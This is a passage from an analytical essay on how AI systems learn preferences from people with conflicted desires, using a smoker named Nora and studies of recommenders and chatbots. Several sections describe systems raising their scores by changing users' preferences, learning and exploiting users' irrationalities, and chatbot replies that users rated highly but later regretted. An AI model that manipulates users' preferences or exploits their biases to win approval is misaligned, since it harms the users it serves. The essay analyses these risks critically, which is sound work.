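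The answer can depend on how the system divides up Nora's preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies a version of the method to a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot has some preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, and a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. The meta-preference eliminates every reward connected with the belt, even those larger than its own weight, because it acts on the weight of each underlying preference, and those weights are small. By the same logic, if Nora's desire to smoke is one preference with a weight of 50, an opposing wish with a weight of 30 reduces it to 20. But if the system records the desire as five preferences of 10 each, such as for cigarettes with coffee, after meals and at parties, the same wish eliminates all five.

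The weights are hard to determine when someone hasn't thought about a question. Armstrong imagines a person with no opinion on liposuction. If she first hears that "lazy people can cheat" with it, she will oppose it, but if she first hears that "efficient people can optimise" with it, she won't. He proposes averaging the weight she would give the issue over many futures in which she considers it without the system steering her. He admits that he still has to define those futures and that a great deal depends on the definition.

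Considering Nora's possible futures also changes how much priority the system gives the values she already has. Armstrong describes a dieter who sees himself as disciplined and badly wants to be slim. The system predicts that he will find dieting miserable, give up, and learn to accept his weight, so it gives his wish to be slim little priority now. That may be kind to him. But if the system predicts that Nora will fail to quit smoking and learn to accept it, it will discount her wish to be rid of the craving, and it will discount that wish more if her addiction is harder to beat.

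*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also takes later preferences into account. One of its tests is whether, at the end of some period, a person still supports the way things went or would prefer a readily available alternative. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on when the period ends. Nora might regret a cigarette the next morning, feel fine about it a year later, and regret it again after a bad scan. If this were the only test, a system could also pass it by talking her out of her regrets.

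### Letting the choice stand

The third rule treats Nora's first-order preference as her actual preference. Caplan takes roughly this view of heavy drinkers. The rule's practical advantages are that the shopper doesn't need to judge how strong or sincere Nora's wish is, and that nobody can use her supposed higher self as an excuse to run her life.

But if she takes the secret pill, that choice should stand just as her choice to smoke does. Applied consistently, the rule requires the shopper to buy her cigarettes while she wants them and to fetch the pill if she asks for it.

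The philosopher Donald Bruckner reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that second-order preferences matter only to actions that change or maintain first-order preferences. He denies that second-order preferences trump first-order ones or give extra force to the first-order preferences they favour.

A careful saver may wish she were keener on spending. That wish gives her no reason to spend money today, because she would still rather save it, and one shopping trip won't make her enjoy spending. Likewise, if Nora wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, refusing one while still craving it doesn't fulfill her wish.

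Bruckner would put second-order preferences into the same ranking as everything else a person cares about. Nora's ranking might look like this, again with invented numbers for the value of an evening.

| | With the craving | Without the craving |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 6 | 0 |
| She abstains | 3 | 10 |

While a smoker has a craving, smoking is worth 6 to her and abstaining is worth 3, so she should smoke. If a pill could remove the craving, she should take it and abstain, because abstaining without the craving is worth 10.

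However, refusing a cigarette may also weaken Nora's craving. Suppose that losing the craving would improve each of the next 300 evenings by 4, or 1,200 in total, and that refusing tonight makes this evening worse by 3. Refusing is then worthwhile if it raises her chance of losing the craving by more than 3/1,200, or a quarter of a percentage point. Since most cigarettes help to maintain an addiction, her second-order preference could be relevant to nearly every one she smokes, even if Bruckner is right. Bruckner's restriction matters much more for the saver, whose habits may not respond to a single purchase.

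His argument also works less well for what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If Nora wants her desire to abstain to prevail tonight, only abstaining will satisfy that volition. The philosopher Gary Watson answers that a volition is just another desire, which joins the conflict without any special authority. If so, we still have to compare its strength with the craving's.

A person may also have preferences about how her preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call *preference-change preferences*. Nora might gladly take the pill but object if her shopping system hid anti-smoking messages in her films, even if both worked equally well. So her wish to lose the craving doesn't give the system permission to remove it in whatever way works.

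### When the higher-order preference looks like the mistake

It is easy to sympathise with a smoker's second-order preference not to want cigarettes. Alicorn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compares two people for whom our sympathies differ. One is a heroin addict who hates wanting heroin and may go into rehab. The other is Larry, who is attracted to his friend Ted but grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong, and desperately wants not to feel this way. Many people say that the desires we endorse best reflect our true selves. Alicorn finds this appealing for the addict but not for Larry, who seems more like a gay man whose upbringing gave him a second-order desire that is alien to him.

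All three rules can fail Larry. If his higher-order preference takes priority, a system should help him suppress his attraction. A weighted sum may lead to the same result, because a desperate wish can reduce the weight of his attraction to zero. Letting his choice stand doesn't help if he always avoids Ted, since the system will infer that he isn't interested.

We should be a little suspicious of our reaction here, since people tend to think someone's true self is whichever side they agree with. One reader of Alicorn's essay offers a reason that depends less on our sympathies. Larry may really want to do the right thing and mistakenly believe that homosexuality is wrong. If he corrected the mistake, he would stop wanting to change. The addict could know everything about heroin and still want to be rid of her craving, because it keeps her from other things she wants.

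Another reader points out that we could describe Larry the other way round. His upbringing may have left him with a first-order disgust at homosexual acts, while his affection for Ted makes him wish that God didn't mind them. If the system follows the higher-order preference, it should then help him overcome the disgust. A rule based on the order of preferences can therefore lead to opposite advice for the same man, depending on which part of his conflict we call first-order.

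In *being wrong in ethics*, Armstrong explains how a system might correct a preference that rests on a false belief. His example is a believer who longs to praise God in heaven. Armstrong assumes that God doesn't exist, though religious readers can substitute a false god from another religion. He divides the longing into parts, such as a liking for humility, the ecstasy of worship, and gratitude to God. The first two can survive without God. Gratitude can too if the believer also feels it towards parents and mentors, but if he feels it only towards God, the system can delete it as an error.

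The believer also assumes, without noticing, that he will still be himself in heaven. But nobody alive could enjoy praising anyone for eternity, so God would have to change the believer's desires, and most of his tastes and his sense of humour would no longer matter. Armstrong finds a milder mistake in his own longing for a world where people help each other spontaneously, because he had assumed it would be as efficient as a market. Once he recognises the mistake and still wants such a world, he no longer counts the preference as wrong.

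We can divide Larry's wish in the same way. He may want to obey God, keep his family's affection, and find a partner in a town with very few gay men. If no God objects to homosexuality, we can delete the first part. The others may rest on accurate beliefs, so he could still have some reason to want to be different, though moving to another town might serve him better. Whoever makes the correction has to take a position that Larry might not accept on whether God exists and what he objects to.

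Huckleberry Finn, a favourite example of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, is harder to correct. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it, and tells them the man on his raft is white. Afterwards, he feels he has done wrong and despises himself for lacking the nerve.

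Huck wants to protect Jim but wishes he were the kind of boy who would hand him over. According to Arpaly, he still deserves moral credit for protecting Jim. During their long journey together, Huck has come to see that Jim is a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. That is a good reason to protect Jim, and Huck's sympathy responds to it even though his considered judgment doesn't.

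If the higher-order preference takes priority, Huck should turn Jim in. The weighted sum may give the same answer even if his sympathy is stronger than his conscience. Suppose his sympathy has a weight of 60 and his conscience a weight of 40. If his conscience counts both for turning Jim in and against the sympathy, protecting Jim gets 60 − 40 = 20 and turning him in gets 40. His sympathy would need to be more than twice as strong as his conscience for the sum to favor protecting Jim.

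A rule of letting the choice stand protects Jim only because Huck happened to follow his sympathy. If Huck had panicked and betrayed Jim while wanting to save him, the same rule would have let the betrayal stand. Correcting Huck's factual beliefs might not be enough to protect Jim either. Huck could know everything about Jim's hopes and fears and still believe that the law makes Jim someone else's property and that he ought to respect the law.

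### Confident but ignorant

The computer scientist Wei Dai raises a similar worry about Armstrong's whole approach, which uses each person's own meta-preferences to decide what she ultimately wants. Wei Dai would be less worried if the person were a careful moral philosopher, but thinks many people have terrible meta-preferences. Even reasonable people have different meta-preferences, which would probably lead them to different values, and those values can't all be right if there are moral facts that hold for everybody.

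Armstrong replies that if someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He accepts that people can hold meta-preferences confidently but out of ignorance, and that his method needs a way to handle these. He is less troubled by the disagreement between people, since on some views the moral facts could differ from person to person.

Giving more weight to ordinary preferences would help Huck, but it would be a mistake for a man who has racist instincts and wishes he didn't, because his meta-preference is better. Someone outside the person therefore has to judge which level is worse before adjusting the weights. Armstrong generally wants to limit such judgments. His method would correct mistakes of fact, but he accepts that it would construct selfish or bigoted preferences for someone who is selfish or bigoted.

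His sorting robot shows how a system might correct an agent's wrong prediction about its own preferences. Before work starts, the robot says it will care equally about its own successes and those of a second robot. Once they are working, it wants at least half the credit. If the robot has a meta-preference for following its later judgment, the system can use the later answer.

This works because the correction satisfies the robot's own meta-preference. A confident but ignorant person may have no such meta-preference. Huck, for example, never asks anyone to check whether his conscience is right.

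People may also reject a correction simply because a machine proposes it. If a system told Nora what she really wanted, she might insist that it was wrong, whatever it said. Armstrong isn't sure how serious this problem is. He thinks the system can ignore her objection if she would object equally to every answer, and can take the difference into account if she would object to some answers more than others.

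### What would she want if she were fully informed?

We might try to avoid choosing between Nora's preferences by asking what she would want if she were better placed to decide. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields define a person's interests by such *idealised preferences*. These are usually what the person would want if they reasoned well, knew all the relevant facts, were under no pressure and had plenty of time to think.

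Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. To say that Nora's real preferences are the ones she would have after calm reflection is to prefer the results of calm reflection to those of excitement or affection. Some people think instead that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones, so we can't assume that calm makes people more coherent.

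For Nora, the answer could depend on which conditions we choose. After a quiet week reading about lung disease, she might want never to smoke again. At the end of a wonderful evening with old friends, knowing the same facts, she might think a few cigarettes a year were worth the risk.

Full information seems easier to defend than calm, because Nora presumably doesn't want to act on false beliefs. But Armstrong points out that some people want to keep certain beliefs, such as religious ones. If we tell a believer what he would want after losing his faith, he may reply that he doesn't want to be guided by the person he would become. Even someone who wants all the facts has to hear them in some order and wording, and the liposuction example shows how much the wording can matter.

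Letting Nora choose the conditions herself may not settle the matter, because she could choose differently at breakfast and at a party. We would then need another of her preferences to decide which choice to follow. If we require that preference to be fully informed as well, we again have to decide what counts as informed. At some point, the shopper has to rely on a meta-preference that Nora simply has, or on one of their own.

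## What happens when AI systems learn from conflicted users

Nora's shopper knew that she wished she didn't want cigarettes, but most systems that learn from people have less information. A video app records what its users watch, a social network records what they click on and reply to, and a chatbot company collects thumbs-up ratings. Engineers who treat these records as preferences favor whatever desire the person acted on at the time, often without noticing that they are doing so.

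### How a longer session can be a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will move it. The host means well, and the platform in their model likewise aims only to make its users happy.

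The user in the model has two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It correctly predicts what will happen once the app is open, so the user is sophisticated in the sense used earlier.

Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever else she could do in that time. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of these is worth v − W to her. Once her interest has run out, the impulsive self may keep her there. It continues with probability p after each item, which adds p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), further items. These are worth nothing to her and still cost her W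 each. Adding the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The table shows what happens as p rises, using the invented values W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 1.6. In the last column, moreish content is also more enjoyable, so v rises by 0.8 × p.

| Moreishness p | Average items per session | Value if v stays the same | Value if v rises with p |
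|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 9 | −1 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −6 | −2.4 |

If the value is negative, she stops opening the app. So if a platform gradually makes its content more moreish while v stays the same, her sessions will grow from 5 items to 8, and then she will leave completely. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the p that produces the longest sessions always leaves her with a value of zero. They think this could explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

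The platform could also have reached 8 items by holding her interest for longer. If p is 0 and q is 0.875, sessions again last 8 items, but they are worth 4.8 to her. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether a session is worth 4.8 to her or nothing. Someone who wrote a browser plugin to improve her feed would have the same problem if they saw only her behaviour.

In the last column, a p of 0.5 is better for her than a p of 0 because the extra enjoyment outweighs the wasted time, so removing everything moreish would be a mistake. A good host would happily refill the salad bowl and wouldn't ban chips. Whether autoplay is harmful likewise depends on what it plays.

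Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. But those preferences rank ways of spending time, so they are first-order. For example, a man can regret spending an hour on cat videos without minding that he likes cats.

### Recommending what people would ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried to measure both sides of the conflict. In their first study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles and rated how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read each one now or save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another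 to predict ideal ones.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the posts, and the system then recommended one of ten other articles to each of them. Each person was randomly assigned to get the article they were predicted to want most (the "actual" algorithm), the one they were predicted to ideally want most (the "ideal" algorithm), or an arbitrary one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two algorithms would have picked different articles. The "actual" algorithm was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" algorithm was more likely to pick personal finance tips.

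| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows. People clicked less on the articles they would ideally want and enjoyed them less, but felt better off. Both algorithms did better than random recommendations on every measure.

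The conflict was also milder than the example of the scandal and the finance tips suggests. In the first study, among people whose two recommendations would have differed, the "ideal" article scored 15 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference, so recommending it would have satisfied their actual preferences almost as well.

The experiment can't show whether a company's users would stay. Each person got one article and had to read it even if they had declined to, and the difference in willingness to use the service again was small. People may also say that finance tips left them better off because finance tips are supposed to.

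Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which makes it a second-order preference, but their question is less precise than their definition. Someone who gives finance tips a high "ideal" rating may wish they appealed to her more, may already want to read them but lack the time, or may think that a responsible adult reads them. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to offer her a way to change her taste in articles, as we offered Nora the pill.

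### What Twitter's users said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

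The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). Participants still wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06). They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so Milli and colleagues conclude that it satisfied the preferences users showed in their behavior better than the ones they stated, especially in politics.

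They then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she said she most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A much larger pool of tweets might have included polite opponents whom people were glad to hear from. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the problem.

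The survey question is about tweets, so the answers are stated first-order preferences. A user might say no to an angry tweet because she wishes anger had less influence on her, or because she finds the tweet tedious. Her answer is probably more considered than a click, but careful thought doesn't make a first-order preference a higher-order one.

People's general values may come closer to what they would endorse. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). The accounts people followed tended to express values similar to the users' own, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

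Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If people often reply to argue, the algorithm will keep showing them posts that they're likely to argue with.

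We can explain this mismatch without a second-order preference, or even a temptation. A man who corrects a stranger's post may be doing what he wants and still not want ten more posts like it. The mistake is in the choice model, which treats a reply as a request for more. The evidence for this account is thin, though. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. In their replication, the algorithm's choices matched Republicans' values very slightly (0.04) but still went against Democrats' (−0.20).

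### Learning from ratings of chatbots

Chatbot companies use people's judgments more directly. They collect ratings of responses, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward when they train the chatbot further. Many also provide a settings page where users can describe what they want.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, checked how well people's descriptions of what they value match their ratings. They used data on 1,396 people who said how important they found seven qualities of a chatbot's responses, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who put more weight on a quality did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on a measure of it computed from the text. But they did favour responses from models that *other participants* had perceived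 as strong on that quality.

A gap between what people say they want and what they reward may therefore come from how researchers measure it. If a woman asks for factual answers and then rewards ones that don't score well on a computed measure of factuality, she may have a different idea of what a factual answer looks like, rather than being conflicted or insincere.

Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. But with a median of six conversations per person, information about an individual improved predictions of her choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. A system that learns so little about someone's taste in answers from six conversations is unlikely to learn what she thinks of that taste.

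Ratings may also reward conversations that people come to regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

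In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes gave the riskier of two responses a higher score.

A user might approve of a message while she is upset and regret it a week later. Training on her rating would then satisfy the wrong preference. Or she might really want somebody else to decide, which Sharma and colleagues also allow for. Their data don't show which is more common, because the users who gave a thumbs-up may not be the ones who had regrets, and one conversation shows little of what a person values.

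A chatbot can ask users what a pattern in their conversation means. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) describes a chatbot that helps people think through a decision. When it would normally have changed the direction of the conversation, it paused, described the pattern it had detected, and asked the user what the pattern meant and how to continue. The 62 users gave nine kinds of explanation across 232 of these pauses, and similar patterns often called for different responses. For example, someone choosing between jobs who never mentions money may have decided that it doesn't matter much, or may not have thought about it.

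*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a reflective conversation, to help them put their values into words for an AI system to follow. It is based on the view that people often form preferences in such conversations instead of reporting ones they already had. If so, whoever designs the questions has some influence over the answers.

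### Keeping the layers together

*Constructive Alignment*, discussed earlier, takes this influence as its starting point. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The identity layer includes higher-order preferences in Frankfurt's sense. The paper proposes limits on how a system meant to make someone's life go well may affect these layers.

One limit concerns *inner coherence*, the degree to which the layers support each other. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on measure the disagreement between the layers at successive times, the system must keep

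D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here ε is the total conflict allowed, and γ ≤ 1 can give less weight to conflict in the distant future.

The paper suggests several measures of D. One uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* to compare the probabilities of the person's actions if each layer were in sole control. For two layers, this ranges from 0, when they agree completely, to 1, when they would never lead to the same action. Suppose Nora's short-term wants would make her smoke on 90% of occasions and her identity would make her smoke on 10%. The divergence is 0.53. If a system helps her weaken the craving until the first figure is 50%, the divergence falls to 0.15.

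But it also falls to 0.15 if the system leaves the craving alone and persuades her to mind it less, until the *second* figure is 50%. Coherence is no reason to prefer one method to the other. Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his craving, would count as perfectly coherent.

The paper also limits how the system may persuade her. The system may not add to her factual errors or shift her preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline, such as leaving her alone. According to the paper, leaving people alone is a poor baseline for addiction, since their preferences may already be changing in a harmful direction. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure the layers, how much conflict to allow and which baseline to use.

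### Changing the preferences a system learns

The limit on influence responds to a hazard that Carroll and colleagues analysed in 2024. *Constructive Alignment* explains that they treat a person's reward function as part of the world the system acts on, so the system's actions can change what she wants as well as what she gets.

When a person's preferences can change, someone has to decide which moment's preferences to use. According to Carroll and colleagues, existing methods make this decision implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences a person had at the start, training on ratings favours those she has after the interaction, and maximising engagement favours those of the moment. If only her later ratings count, a system can raise its score by changing her preferences so that she gives higher ratings.

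Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which an AI system takes only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. The table applies this rule to Nora, using invented scores.

| What the system does | Nora as she is now | Nora if she became content to smoke | Nora if she lost the craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
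| Persuades her to stop minding the craving | −4 | 6 | −5 |
| Helps her to lose the craving | 5 | −3 | 6 |

If only the ratings Nora gives afterwards count, persuading her and helping her both score 6. The cautious rule blocks the persuasion, but it also blocks the help she wants, because a Nora who was content to smoke would have objected to it. The rule therefore allows only doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* also objects that the rule would often recommend inaction.

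It isn't clear how much today's systems change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. But emotions are temporary. Milli and colleagues cite later research on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. That research compared users of the same platforms, so it couldn't detect effects that the algorithms have on all users by changing what people post.

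### Learning a person's weak spots

A system can also do harm without changing anyone's preferences, by learning which mistakes a person makes and exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated this in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. Their simulated system recommends one of 1,000 videos each day, with the goal of getting the user to watch it to the end.

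Each video has five features that bear on the user's preferences, such as its genre and storyline, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Let a be the squared distance between the video and what she likes, and b the squared distance between its tricks and the ones that work best on her. Then

chance that she watches to the end = e^(−a − b)

value to her of watching = 10 − 100a

A value of 0 means the video is as good as what she would have done instead. Suppose one video has a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, and another has a = 0.15 and b = 0.1. She has a 47% chance of finishing the first, which is worth 5 to her, and a 78% chance of finishing the second, which is worth −5. A system that maximizes finished videos will recommend the second.

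Gorman and Armstrong averaged results over 150 simulated users. When a system knew everything about the user and picked the video she was most likely to finish, she finished about 77% of the time and got an average reward of about −2.4. When such a system instead picked the video she would like best, she finished only 46% of the time but got about +3. Among the systems that aimed for finished videos, the one that started out knowing only her preferences did the least harm at first, but it became more harmful as it learned her irrationalities from what she watched.

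The direction of these results is unsurprising, since the simulation treats the tricks as worthless to the user. The simulation also suggests that the system's aim matters more than its knowledge, since the system that gave users +3 would have been no more dangerous if it had known every trick that worked on them. Gorman and Armstrong worry about the period before designers get the aim right, when knowledge of people's irrationalities is most open to abuse. They conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour.

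This is awkward for anyone who wants to infer preferences with a better choice model. Evans and colleagues can infer that a diner prefers the vegetarian café partly by estimating how strongly she discounts the future, but a doughnut company could use the same estimate to decide where to open its next shop. Learning values directly doesn't fully avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which statements and ratings express a person's values.

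### The case for following choices

A designer who overrules people's clicks for their own good has to rely on other evidence, such as "ideal" ratings and survey answers, which is also doubtful. These may reflect a sense of duty, a wish to impress or a passing mood, while a click is at least something the person did when she could have chosen not to.

Some people also know exactly what they are choosing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), most participants with strong views on manipulative behaviour by chatbots objected to it, but a smaller group accepted it because they enjoyed the comfort or the praise. One of them asked a chatbot to estimate their IQ and was pleased to get a definite number, even though they didn't entirely believe the flattering answer. Correcting this person's "bias" would take away something they wanted and understood.

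The stronger reason to follow people's choices is that overruling them gives somebody a great deal of power. Sharma and colleagues have as much reason as anyone to distrust ratings, but they warn that an AI system may disempower users if it replaces their value judgments with its own, even if it is meant to help. A system that serves each person's own ideals avoids imposing a single view of the good life, which Khambatta and colleagues see as an advantage over ordinary nudges. But such a system would have sent Larry articles about overcoming his attraction to men, while one that followed his clicks might have let him read about something else.

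Following clicks isn't neutral, however, when the same company selects what people can click on. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform tries more moreish content, sees longer sessions, and treats them as approval, although the user never asked for the change. Respecting her choices would have to include her choices about the feed. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people tell an algorithm to show them, for example, more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, whatever their clicks imply. Nora could then ask for fewer films with smoking in them, and change her mind later without convincing anyone.

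Such controls already exist in a limited form, but Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often struggled to make their recommendations match what they said they wanted. Better controls would help people who know they need them, but a naive user who is sure she will stop after one more video has no reason to open the settings.
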